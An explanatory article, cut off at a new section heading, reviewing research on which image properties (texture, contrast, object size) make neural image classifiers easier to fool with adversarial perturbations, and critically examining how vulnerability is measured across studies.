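# Which image properties make classifiers easier to fool: texture smoothness, background-foreground contrast and object size

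## How classifiers are fooled and how an image's vulnerability is scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "whale" or "harp", to a digital picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which have many numerical parameters that an algorithm has tuned on labelled examples. Researchers have known since 2013 that a slight, carefully computed change to the pixels can make such a classifier return a wrong label, often with high confidence, even though a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example.

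Most researchers in this area study which classifiers are easy to fool, but some study which images fool them most easily, because images differ consistently in how much they must be changed to cause an error. Researchers have considered three visible properties as possible predictors of an image's vulnerability: smooth texture, low contrast between an object and its background, and small object size. Testing these predictors requires a way to score vulnerability, and the several existing scores do not always agree.

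### Pixels, scores and budgets

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. The list has 150,528 entries for a 224 × 224 pixel image, a common input size, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store each entry as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so the smallest step is 1/255. The classifier uses the list to compute a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images, has ten.

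If an image's pixel values change gradually, so do the classifier's scores for each class, until at some point a different class has the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the top two classes tie. An image near this boundary needs only a small change to be classified differently.

A "small" perturbation is commonly defined by one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains how such limits work. Under this norm, a perturbation budget (epsilon) of 8/255 means that an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than that amount. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Switching one number from 0 to 1 measures 1 in both norms, which is the largest possible change in L-infinity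 but a modest one in L2. Shifting all 150,528 numbers by 4/255 is a small change in L-infinity but measures about 6.1 in L2. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses 4/255 and 3.0 as its reference budgets for ImageNet, so that shift would satisfy the L-infinity limit but be about twice the L2 limit.

Neither norm measures how visible a perturbation is. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* that whether a person notices a perturbation depends on the image content it is added to. Speckle that disappears in gravel may stand out against a clear sky, even though it has the same size under both norms. This matters when comparing smooth images with rough ones.

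### The minimum perturbation

The most direct score for an image's vulnerability is its minimum perturbation, which is the smallest change, in the chosen norm, that alters a given model's answer. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use this quantity to define a classifier's robustness at an image. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, treat it as a property of the image, its "attackability".

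For a linear classifier the minimum has an exact formula. Suppose there are two classes. The classifier multiplies each pixel value x by a fixed weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive score s means one class, a negative score the other. If an attacker changes each pixel by some amount δ, the score moves by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ, and to flip the answer it has to move by |s| in the right direction. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the best plan is to spend the full ε on every pixel, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then moves by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The bracket is the L1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁. Setting the movement equal to |s| gives:

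minimum L-infinity perturbation = |s| / ‖w‖₁

Under L2 the attacker has a fixed total length to spend, and the best plan is to change each pixel in proportion to its weight, which is the same as heading for the boundary at a right angle. A step of length r in that direction moves the score by r‖w‖₂, so:

minimum L2 perturbation = |s| / ‖w‖₂

Strictly, these distances bring the picture onto the boundary, and crossing it takes a hair more. (The DeepFool algorithm overshoots by 2% for this reason.)

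For example, a picture might have 100 pixels, a weight of 0.5 on each and a score of 0.4. The L1 norm of the weights is 50, so the minimum perturbation is 0.4/50 = 0.008 per pixel, about 2/255. The L2 norm of the weights is √(100 × 0.25) = 5, so the minimum perturbation in L2 is 0.4/5 = 0.08. Both results describe the same change of 0.008 to every pixel. An attacker who could change only one pixel would have to change it by 0.8, most of the way from black to white. With 10,000 pixels and the same weights and score, 0.00008 per pixel is enough. The core of the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) is that many tiny changes across a long list of numbers add up to one large change in the score.

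With more than two classes, the calculation compares the highest-scoring class with each of the others. For each pair, it divides the gap between their scores by the norm of the difference between their weights, then keeps the smallest result.

A linear classifier with two classes uses the same weights for every picture, so the denominator never varies. Pictures therefore rank by |s| alone, and L-infinity and L2 put them in the same order. In a neural network, the scores respond to the pixels at different rates in different pictures, so a picture can be fragile because the leading class barely leads or because the scores around it change steeply. The ranking can also depend on the norm. Göpfert and colleagues give an example in which a set of points all lie at L2 distance 1 from a parabolic boundary but at various L-infinity distances.

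### Attacks as measuring instruments

Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers estimate the minimum by running an attack. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, the number that training reduces. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss and how fast the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step that changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear model, this step is the same as the best plan derived above.

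For a network it is a rough guess, because the gradient changes along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation of an image. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made the standard tool in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps instead. It recomputes the gradient at each step and returns any pixel that has gone outside the budget to within it. Researchers can estimate the minimum by repeating an attack at different budgets and searching for the smallest that works; *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes a binary search of this kind. DeepFool uses no budget and applies the linear formula repeatedly, each time with the gradient at the current point.

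All these methods give only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier, because failing to find a smaller one doesn't prove that none exists. This bound can be well above the true minimum. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found perturbations averaging 0.19% of the image's own L2 length, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because they ran it with one budget for all pictures and it isn't designed to keep the L2 norm small. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) gives a cleaner check by comparing PGD with exactly computed minimums. PGD from a single random start nearly always succeeded when the true minimum was small, but much less often as the minimum approached the budget. Pictures whose true minimum is just within the budget are therefore the most likely to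 be wrongly classed as resistant.

The choice of attack matters less for ranking images than for certifying their robustness. Raina and Gales measured minimum perturbations with FGSM and five other attacks, for three networks on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100. The rank correlation between FGSM and the other attacks ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. The perturbation sizes differed a lot between attacks, and Raina and Gales set the threshold for a "robust" image at 0.39 under FGSM and 0.10 under PGD.

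Computing a gradient requires full access to the model. An attacker without it can compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and use it against the target. This often works, and researchers call it transfer. Transfer is a weaker test than a full-access attack. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues stayed correct on 46% of images under full-access attack and on more than 64% under transferred or other limited-access attacks. Transfer also makes a picture's score harder to interpret. A picture may survive a transferred attack because it is resistant, or because the surrogate's boundary lies somewhere else and the perturbation pointed the wrong way. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026), which ranks pictures by the texture inside the object, relies on transfer for many of its tests.

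The network with the 46% figure had gone through adversarial training, which repeatedly generates perturbed images and tunes the model to label them correctly. Ordinarily trained networks are much easier to fool. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that an ordinarily trained network got 60% of CIFAR-10 images wrong at a budget of 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and all of them at 8/255. The ten adversarially trained ImageNet models that Scionis and colleagues tested still labelled between 27% and 54% of images correctly at 4/255.

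### Success rate, and how it can reverse a ranking

The other main score is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images that are misclassified at a fixed budget. For one image and one model the result is only yes or no, so researchers average over several models or over a group of similar images. The score takes little compute, but it ignores how large a perturbation each image needed. An image first misclassified at 0.5/255 and one first misclassified at 7.5/255 count the same at a budget of 8/255. If every image is misclassified, as with the ordinary CIFAR-10 network above, the score cannot rank them.

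A simple relation connects the scores. The share of images that stay correct at a given budget is the share whose minimum perturbation exceeds it, which Scionis and colleagues use to draw a curve over all budgets. A success rate is a reading at one point on that curve, and curves can cross. Here is an invented case with two photographs and four models, where the first four columns give the minimum perturbation in units of 1/255:

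| Photograph | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average minimum | Success rate at 2/255 | Success rate at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 100% |

By average minimum perturbation B is the more vulnerable picture. At a budget of 2/255 A is, and at 4/255 it is B again.

Such crossings occur in real data, at least between models. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Risse and colleagues, an adversarially trained network made fewer errors than a rival defence at 1/255 (38% against 43%) but more at 4/255 (68% against 57%). The order of groups of images can reverse in the same way, so a claim that small objects make classifiers easier to fool at 8/255 need not hold at 2/255.

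Papers also differ on whether to count pictures that the model misclassified before the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* leaves them out. Liang and colleagues divide by all images, and their formula counts any wrong label after the attack as a success. Including these pictures can make one group look more vulnerable even when the attack works equally well on both. Suppose a model initially mislabels 30 of 100 small-object pictures and 10 of 100 large-object ones, and an attack then flips half of the rest in each group. The success rate is 50% for both groups if only the initially correct pictures count, but 65% for small objects and 55% for large ones if all pictures count. If small, faint or smooth objects are harder to recognise even without an attack, part of their apparent vulnerability may be errors that the attack didn't cause.

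### What the visible properties mean

Texture intensity measures how much brightness varies between nearby pixels. In a photograph of a black Labrador on a lawn, the dog's coat is smooth because neighbouring pixels have almost the same brightness, while the grass varies much more. Liang and colleagues compute texture intensity with the Sobel filter, which responds to brightness differences between the pixels on opposite sides of each point. They add up the absolute responses and divide by the size of the image. Because the score covers the whole image, a photograph can score high even if the labelled object in it is smooth.

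Global contrast is the spread of pixel values over the entire image. It is large here because the dog's coat is black and the fence is white, and fog would reduce it. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, give its usual form as a difference in luminance divided by the average luminance. Foreground-background contrast is how much the dog differs from its surroundings in brightness, colour or texture. If a black rug were placed under the dog, this contrast would fall sharply, but global contrast would hardly change because the fence would still be white.

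Measures of contrast and texture overlap. Halving every pixel's distance from mid-grey halves both the global spread of pixel values and every Sobel response, so a washed-out picture also scores as a smooth one. Liang and colleagues describe easily fooled images as having both weaker textures and lower contrast, but they give a formula only for texture.

The object area ratio is the share of an image's pixels that the object occupies. If a dog covers 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph, the ratio is about 10%. Resolution is the total number of pixels in the image. Shrinking the photograph to 112 × 112 lowers the resolution but leaves the ratio at about 10%, since the dog now covers about 1,250 of 12,544 pixels. Cropping the original to a 112 × 112 window around the dog raises the ratio to about 40%, because the dog still covers 5,000 pixels. Enlarging that crop to 224 × 224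 leaves the ratio at 40%. Pan and Zufelt use "image size" to mean resolution, so their experiments on it do not test whether small objects make classifiers easier to fool.

Routine image preprocessing also changes these quantities. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) follows a common test procedure that resizes the image to slightly more than the target resolution (the target divided by 0.875) and then keeps only the centre. On a square image, this removes nearly a quarter of the area, so a centrally placed dog that filled 10% of the original fills about 13% of the classifier's input. A tighter crop would raise that share further, but it may show only a detail of the object or miss it altogether, according to *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019).

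## Large-scale tests of whether the same images are always easy to fool

Researchers measure an image's vulnerability by attacking a model, so a small minimum perturbation may reflect the image or only a quirk of that model. If each model had its own set of fragile images, no feature of a picture could predict vulnerability in general, and a link with texture, contrast or object size on one model would be an accident of its training. Several groups have therefore attacked the same images on many networks to see whether the same ones are vulnerable on each.

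### Seven networks and 19,025 photographs

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether the same ImageNet images are easy to attack across seven networks. Five (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the image. The other two, ViT-B and ViT-L, were vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence. The researchers kept only the 19,025 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven networks classified correctly, so errors made before the attack could not inflate the results. This discarded 62% of the images, including the hardest, so the differences they found are among fairly easy photographs.

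They attacked every image on every network with PGD and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. PGD had a budget of 38/255, more than nine times the 4/255 that Scionis and colleagues use for ImageNet. Each attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, but a transfer counted as a success whenever the second network gave any wrong label. The seven networks form 42 ordered pairs of surrogate and target, so the two attacks give 84 attempts per image and 1,598,100 in total. Of these, 294,368 succeeded, about 18%.

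Transfer success varied widely between images. For 3,445 images, 18% of the set, no perturbation transferred in any surrogate-target pair with either attack. About 1,213 images transferred more than 25 times out of a possible 42. One or two surrogates can't account for such a count, because each has only six targets, so more than 25 successes require at least five of the seven surrogates.

Some unevenness would arise by chance, and the attempts are not independent, because each surrogate's six targets are tested with perturbations from the same attack run. In the extreme case, all six would fail or survive together, leaving 14 independent runs per image (seven networks times two attacks). At a success rate of 18%, about 6% of the images (roughly 1,100) would escape every run. Ozbulak and colleagues found three times as many, so something about the images themselves must affect whether attacks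 succeed.

The 3,445 images may not be robust, though, because they were tested only with transferred perturbations. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reports that when perturbations are small, a sizable share of the successful ones exploit flaws peculiar to one model and transfer very poorly. An image can therefore have a transfer count of zero even if every network is easy to fool on it, each in a different way.

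### Images that ordinary noise can flip

Ozbulak and colleagues also changed the same images without using a network to compute the changes. They added uniform or Gaussian random noise and, separately, made a "contrast change", all within the limit of 38/255. At least one of these changes altered the predicted label of 9,392 images, 49% of the set, on at least one network.

The count of 9,392 noise-sensitive images is generous, because one error on any of seven networks was enough and the researchers drew fresh noise several times if the first attempt failed. Even so, by their figures, all 9,392 are among the 15,580 images that transferred at least once in the attacks, so ordinary noise flipped none of the 3,445 that never did. Within the 15,580, the noise-sensitive images also transferred far more readily than the rest. For such images, the size of an adversarial perturbation may matter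 more than the careful computation behind it.

The "contrast change" is misnamed, because it changes the brightness of the whole image. It adds the same constant to every pixel, trying each value from −38 to 38. Differences between pixels stay the same except where a pixel reaches pure black or white, so contrast and texture change little. The experiment shows that some images are sensitive to brightness, but it doesn't test whether classifiers are easier to fool on low-contrast images.

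### The 12.5-point gap between random samples

Researchers often attack only 1,000 ImageNet images to save computing time, so Ozbulak and colleagues compared 10,000 random samples of that size. For PGD perturbations computed on ViT-B and tried on ViT-L, the transfer rate averaged 44.7% but ranged from 38.7% to 51.2% depending on the sample.

That gap is weak evidence that some images are inherently fragile, because sampling error alone would produce a gap of about the same size. If 44.7% of all images transfer, the rate in a random sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Among 10,000 such samples, the lowest and highest rates should be almost four standard deviations from the average, at roughly 39% and 51%. Two samples picked at random would typically differ by only about two points, so the choice of sample usually affects a benchmark much less than the gap suggests.

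When the researchers removed the quarter of images with the most clear-cut predictions and the quarter with the least clear-cut, the reported gap shrank to 7.6 points, but sampling error alone should have kept it near 11. The case for fragile images depends on the transfer counts, which are harder to explain by chance.

### The image matters more than the particular perturbation

A high transfer count might still come from an unusually effective perturbation rather than from the image itself. Separating the two explanations requires computing many perturbations for the same image. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, did this with 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They computed 100 perturbations per digit on one network, then tried each on 100 other networks that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random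 starting weights. For every perturbation, they recorded the share of the 100 networks it fooled.

That share had an average standard deviation of 0.02 between perturbations of the same digit, compared with 0.18 over all perturbations of all digits. In a second experiment, with 100 images from CIFAR-10 and a larger network, the corresponding figures were 0.19 and 0.45. In both experiments, the starting image is a better predictor of an attack's chance of success than the perturbation used.

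Katzir and Elovici also tried the MNIST perturbations on random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. Success rates on the forests and on neural networks had a correlation of only 0.24, so an image on which neural networks are easy to fool need not be one on which a different kind of classifier is. An image's vulnerability is a tendency that shows in averages over many attempts, and individual outcomes were hard to predict even between near-identical networks. The researchers computed matching perturbations on two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Among perturbations that fooled at least one target, the two surrogates gave the same outcome just 27% of the time.

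### Vulnerable and resistant images on CIFAR

Raina and Gales measured the smallest perturbation that changed a network's label for small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They called an image attackable on a given network if FGSM could do this with a perturbation below 0.05, about 13 of the 255 brightness levels, and robust if FGSM needed more than 0.39, about 99 levels. Many images fell between the two thresholds and counted as neither. Under PGD, the threshold for an attackable image was 0.03. They called an image universally attackable, or universally robust, if it met the threshold on every network considered.

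The close agreement they found between attacks holds for one network at a time, which leaves open whether two networks would agree.

Raina and Gales built a detector to estimate the probability that an image is attackable. They took three trained networks (a VGG, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet) and fed each one's internal representation of an image into a small additional network, which learned to estimate that probability. They averaged the three estimates, then tested the detector on new images and on a fourth network, a wide ResNet, that they had not used in training the detector. They built a separate version to detect robust images.

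The comparison method uses confidence, the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen class. It treats low confidence as a sign of an attackable image and high confidence as a sign of a robust one. One version uses the wide ResNet's own confidence, and another uses the combined confidence of the other three networks. The table gives each method's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that belong to the group with the share of the group that the method flags. A perfect score is 1.

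| Images to find on the wide ResNet | Dataset | Attack | Its own confidence | Confidence of the three others | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| Attackable | CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Attackable | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.694 | 0.776 | 0.797 |
| Attackable | CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.886 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| Robust | CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
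| Robust | CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
| Robust | CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.195 | 0.291 | 0.146 |
| Robust | CIFAR-100 | PGD | 0.088 | 0.114 | 0.307 |

F1 depends heavily on how common a group is, which can make the scores for attackable images look high. If a share p of all images are attackable, a useless detector that flags every image scores 2p/(1 + p), or 0.82 when p is 70%. The detector being evaluated succeeds most clearly on the robust images of CIFAR-100, where it scores more than twice as high as confidence does.

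The same formula gives a rough check on agreement between networks. Raina and Gales also scored the methods on finding images that are attackable on the wide ResNet but on none of the other three networks. The best F1 scores were between 0.006 and 0.018. If a share p of the images belongs to this group, flagging every image would score 2p/(1 + p), and the best score can't be lower than that, so the group must contain fewer than 1% of the images. Almost every image that was attackable on the wide ResNet was therefore attackable on at least one of the other three. Some of this overlap would occur by chance if a large share of images counts as attackable on each network, so it is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems.

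Images robust on all four networks were also rare. By the same reasoning, they made up at most 1.5% of images under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD.

### How much the classifier's confidence explains

If the same images are fragile on many networks, the simplest explanation is that they are hard for networks to classify. Ozbulak and colleagues tested this by dividing the second-highest class probability by the highest. This ratio is near 0 when one class is much more probable than any other, and near 1 when the top two are almost equally probable.

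The ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with an image's transfer count. Its correlation with the size of the perturbation needed was −0.62 in L2 and −0.63 in L-infinity, so images with a close runner-up tended to need smaller changes. Among the tenth of images with the highest ratios, 72.8% of PGD perturbations transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, compared with 27.5% among the tenth with the lowest. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the figures were 44.2% and 3.8%.

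A link of this kind is almost built in. Networks turn class scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In the ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

ratio = e^−(gap between the two highest scores)

A score gap of 1 gives a ratio of 0.37, and a gap of 5 gives 0.007. The ratio therefore carries the same information as the score gap, which is the numerator in the linear formula for the minimum perturbation. It leaves out the denominator, which is how steeply the scores change as the pixels change. This may be why the correlation reaches only about 0.6. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit on the ratio accounts for about 38% of the variation in L2 perturbation size and 27% of the variation in transfer count.

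Raina and Gales conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for an image's distance from the decision boundary. The table supports this for CIFAR-100 but much less clearly for CIFAR-10, so "incomplete" would be fairer than "inadequate". On CIFAR-10, confidence is better than the detector at finding robust images under both attacks, and under FGSM the wide ResNet's own confidence is also slightly better at finding attackable ones. The detector is better than confidence on CIFAR-10 at finding images that are attackable or robust on all four networks, which is the task Raina and Gales designed it for.

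It also matters which network's confidence one uses. Levy, Amit and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, point out that Ozbulak and colleagues used probabilities from the network under attack, which a real attacker usually cannot see. Levy and colleagues instead ranked images by a single surrogate's confidence, or by how much random noise disturbed that confidence. The ranking helped in only 45 of 100 combinations of dataset, surrogate and target, and then only for the top-ranked image. Yet in the table above, the combined confidence of three other networks works about as well as the target's own, and sometimes better. A single network's confidence seems to include a good deal of noise that averaging removes.

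Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, give a reason to expect the same images to be easy to fool on different networks. They compared each image's internal representation, layer by layer, with those of the training images, and recorded the first layer after which the nearest matches always agreed with the network's final prediction. This layer was early for easy images and late for confusing or mislabelled ones. It was highly consistent between networks with different starting weights and between networks of similar design. Images with an early layer also had a larger lead for the top class over the others and needed larger adversarial perturbations. Much of an image's vulnerability across networks may therefore come from its being difficult for all of them, even without an attack.

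### Scores from gradients and from several models

In *Quantifying and Exploiting Adversarial Vulnerability*, Karunanayake, Silva and colleagues (2025) score each image by the share of its gradient entries that are zero after very small values are set to zero. Images with fewer zeros were more vulnerable, which makes sense because an attacker then has more pixels that can raise the loss. Across their datasets, the images with the fewest zeros were on average 34.5% more susceptible to attack than randomly chosen ones, and the score carried over from one network design to another.

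The share of zeros in the gradient partly measures confidence, so it is not a separate measure of the steepness that the confidence ratio leaves out. With the usual loss function, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. An image that a network classifies with near certainty will have many tiny gradient entries for that reason alone, which raises the share of zeros.

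Levy and colleagues compute a perturbation on one surrogate, show the attacked image to three other networks, and average the drop in the probability those networks assign to the correct class. They then rank the images from largest average drop to smallest. The target has a different design from all of these networks, except in some tests where it was a vision transformer and one of the others was a transformer of another size.

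On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, unranked PGD perturbations succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on the surrogate and target. Among the top 5% of the ranking, between 93% and 100% succeeded. Levy and colleagues excluded images that were misclassified before the attack, so initial errors do not explain the gain. The gain is less surprising than it looks because the score itself comes from an attack. The result shows that a perturbation that fools three networks will probably fool a fourth. This is good evidence that networks share weaknesses, but the ranking can predict an image's vulnerability only after an attack has measured it.

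The researchers also kept the image fixed and ranked about 25 perturbations of it. Choosing the best perturbation raised the success rate only modestly and helped less than choosing the best image. This agrees with what Katzir and Elovici found on much smaller images.

### Newer networks

The networks tested by Ozbulak, Raina and Levy and their colleagues all date from 2021 or earlier, and most had ordinary training. No one seems to have directly repeated the seven-network count on newer models. In the closest test, Liang and colleagues ranked the ImageNet validation images by vulnerability once, then tried transferred attacks on a range of targets, including ConvNeXt, Swin and BEiT networks and six adversarially trained models. Both ordinary and adversarially trained targets were easier to fool on the images ranked most vulnerable than on random images.

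This suggests that newer designs retain some consistency, but the evidence is weaker than a count over identical, correctly classified images would be, because Liang and colleagues include images that the target already misclassified, and adversarially trained models misclassify many images. They also compare their ranking only with random selection, so it is unknown whether confidence or a gradient score would have picked out the same images.

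### What these scores reveal about the picture

Confidence, the learned detector, the share of zero gradients and the several-model ranking all need at least one trained network, and Liang and colleagues object that none of them corresponds to anything a person could see in the image. Suppose three photographs of dogs all have a probability ratio of 0.8. In the first, the dog is tiny, and in the second, fog has washed out its coat. The third is a sharp close-up of a breed that looks almost exactly like another breed in the list of classes. The ratio doesn't show that only the first two photographs involve size, contrast or texture.

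The third kind of case is common in ImageNet, which has many closely related classes. Ozbulak and colleagues looked at which wrong labels their successful perturbations produced. For a typical class, five of the 999 possible wrong labels accounted for 58.9% of the errors, and these were usually close relatives of the correct one. An image's vulnerability therefore depends partly on which labels are available. If the classes with many close relatives also happen to contain smoother or smaller objects, texture or size will appear to predict vulnerability even if it has no effect. Comparing images within the same class reduces the risk of this error.

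## Ranking images by object size and texture

Liang and colleagues tried to predict an image's vulnerability to attack from its visible features, without using a classifier. Their study, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, is the most direct test so far of object size and texture as predictors. Their score, object texture intensity (OTI), is low if the object is small, smooth or both. Attacks succeeded more often on low-scoring images, by 12 to 14 percentage points in most tests. However, the score combines size with texture, and the success rate includes errors that the attack did not cause.

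### Measuring texture with the Sobel filter

In the horizontal direction, the Sobel filter takes a pixel's three neighbours on the right (r₁, r₂, r₃) and the three on the left (l₁, l₂, l₃), counts the middle one on each side twice, and subtracts:

horizontal response = (r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃) − (l₁ + 2l₂ + l₃)

A second version does the same with the neighbours above and below. On the smooth coat of a black dog, the left neighbours might all be 0.10 and the right ones 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. The response is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. At the edge of a blade of grass, left and right values of 0.3 and 0.5 give a response of 0.8. The sign only shows which side is brighter, so Liang and colleagues use the absolute value.

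This is a rough measure of texture. Stripes one pixel wide produce no response, because the neighbours on either side of any pixel are identical. A sharp outline produces a strong response even if the surfaces on both sides are smooth.

### Finding the object

Computing the score also requires a mask, which has a 1 for every pixel of the object and a 0 everywhere else. For ImageNet, Liang and colleagues got their masks from VST, a saliency detection network that marks the part of a picture most likely to catch a viewer's eye. They chose this shortcut because the labelled object in an ImageNet picture is usually also the eye-catching one. But if a photograph labelled "sturgeon" shows an angler holding the fish, VST may mark the angler too.

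Liang and colleagues call OTI "model-free". It needs no classifier, but on ImageNet it relies on a trained network to mask the object. Background-foreground contrast could therefore affect the score. If an object blends into its surroundings, the network may mark only part of it, which reduces the object's measured area and lowers its OTI.

### The three formulas

Liang and colleagues define three scores. In simplified form, for an image with n pixels:

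object area ratio = (number of object pixels) / n

image texture intensity = (sum of absolute Sobel responses over the whole image) / n

OTI = (sum of absolute Sobel responses over the object only) / n

The published formulas also divide by the number of colour channels. Because the mask has only one channel, an object that fills a colour image has an area ratio of 1/3 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the ranking, since it shrinks every colour image's ratio by the same factor.

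OTI can be split into two parts. If the object has k pixels and the responses inside it add up to T, then

OTI = T/n = (k/n) × (T/k) = object area ratio × average texture inside the object

Two different images can therefore have the same score. A smooth whale that fills 80% of the frame, with an average texture of 0.05, scores 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A shaggy dog that fills 20% of the frame, with an average texture of 0.2, scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If attacks succeed unusually often on low-scoring images, the cause could be small objects, smooth objects or both. The ranking will mostly follow whichever factor varies more across images. If area varied fortyfold across a dataset and texture only fourfold, OTI would be close to a ranking by size.

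The object's outline also adds to the score, because the filter compares pixels just inside the edge with pixels just outside it. A round object covering 10% of a 224 × 224 image has a radius of about 40 pixels, and about 5% of its pixels lie on the rim. If the filter responds ten times as strongly there as in the interior, the rim supplies about a third of the object's OTI. A smooth black dog would score higher on snow than on a black rug, so OTI partly measures foreground-background contrast.

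### Attacks on ImageNet

In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues ranked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images by OTI. They compared the attack success rate on the 5,000 lowest-scoring images with the rate for random selection, which equals the average over all images. They used six attacks from 2023 and 2024 and computed the perturbations on two surrogates, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The eight targets included both convolutional networks and transformers, but no vision-language models, which match pictures with written descriptions.

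Three further tests varied the attack or the target. One computed perturbations on groups of three surrogates together, another used targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, and the third used six adversarially trained targets. The table shows how much higher the success rate was for the lowest-scoring tenth of images than for randomly selected images.

| Test | Surrogate | Budget | Gain (percentage points) |
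|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, single surrogate | ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 | 10/255 | 13.39 |
| Untargeted, several surrogates | Three groups of three networks | 10/255 | 13.55 |
| Targeted | ResNet-50 | 16/255 | 6.79 |
| Adversarially trained targets | ResNet-50 | Not stated | 12.24 |

Chance cannot explain gains this large. Liang and colleagues ran each test only once, but with 5,000 images the sampling error on a single target is less than one percentage point. The comparison also slightly understates the difference, because the average over all images includes the lowest-scoring tenth. When that tenth is compared with only the other 90% of images, the gain rises from 13.39 points to 14.9.

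Still, a weak link could produce a gain of this kind. If OTI and vulnerability both followed bell curves and attacks succeeded on 65% of all images, a correlation of about 0.2 would produce a gain of 13 points in the tenth of images with the lowest OTI. OTI would then account for about 5% of the variation in vulnerability. Confidence may be a stronger predictor. In one of the comparisons by Ozbulak and colleagues, the PGD transfer rate averaged 86.0% for the tenth of images with the closest runner-up class and 67.2% for all images, a difference of about 19 points. The two gains are only roughly comparable because the networks, attacks and budgets differed.

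Liang and colleagues also measured how large a perturbation each image needed, so the comparison does not depend on a single perturbation budget. They used two query-based attacks, which repeatedly send altered images to the target classifier and adjust them based on its outputs. One attack keeps the perturbation's L-infinity norm small, and the other keeps its L2 norm small. Low-OTI images needed smaller perturbations under both attacks. The test used only 1,000 images, so the lowest tenth contained 100. An image that the classifier already mislabels needs no perturbation, and Liang and colleagues give no separate rule for such images.

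### Object size predicts better than whole-image texture

To see which part of the score matters, Liang and colleagues repeated the single-surrogate test with images ranked by object area ratio alone and by image texture intensity alone. Both rankings did better than random selection. Area generally did better than whole-image texture, and OTI did better than either for all six attacks and both surrogates.

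This is good evidence that object size carries information of its own. The evidence on texture is less direct. Liang and colleagues say whole-image texture performs worse because it includes the background. They did not rank images by average texture inside the object, which is the part of OTI that doesn't depend on area. However, OTI differs from the area ratio only in that part, so its better performance suggests that the object's texture adds information.

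There is no such test for contrast, and Liang and colleagues support their claim about it only with photographs of sturgeon. The attack succeeded more often on murky underwater pictures than on clear ones taken above the surface. Underwater pictures also differ in colour and background, so this comparison doesn't isolate contrast. Pan and Zufelt varied contrast deliberately, which is a much better way to study it. Liang and colleagues support their claim about size in the same way as their claim about contrast, using pictures of harps. The images that resisted the attack typically showed larger harps.

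### Polyps in the gut

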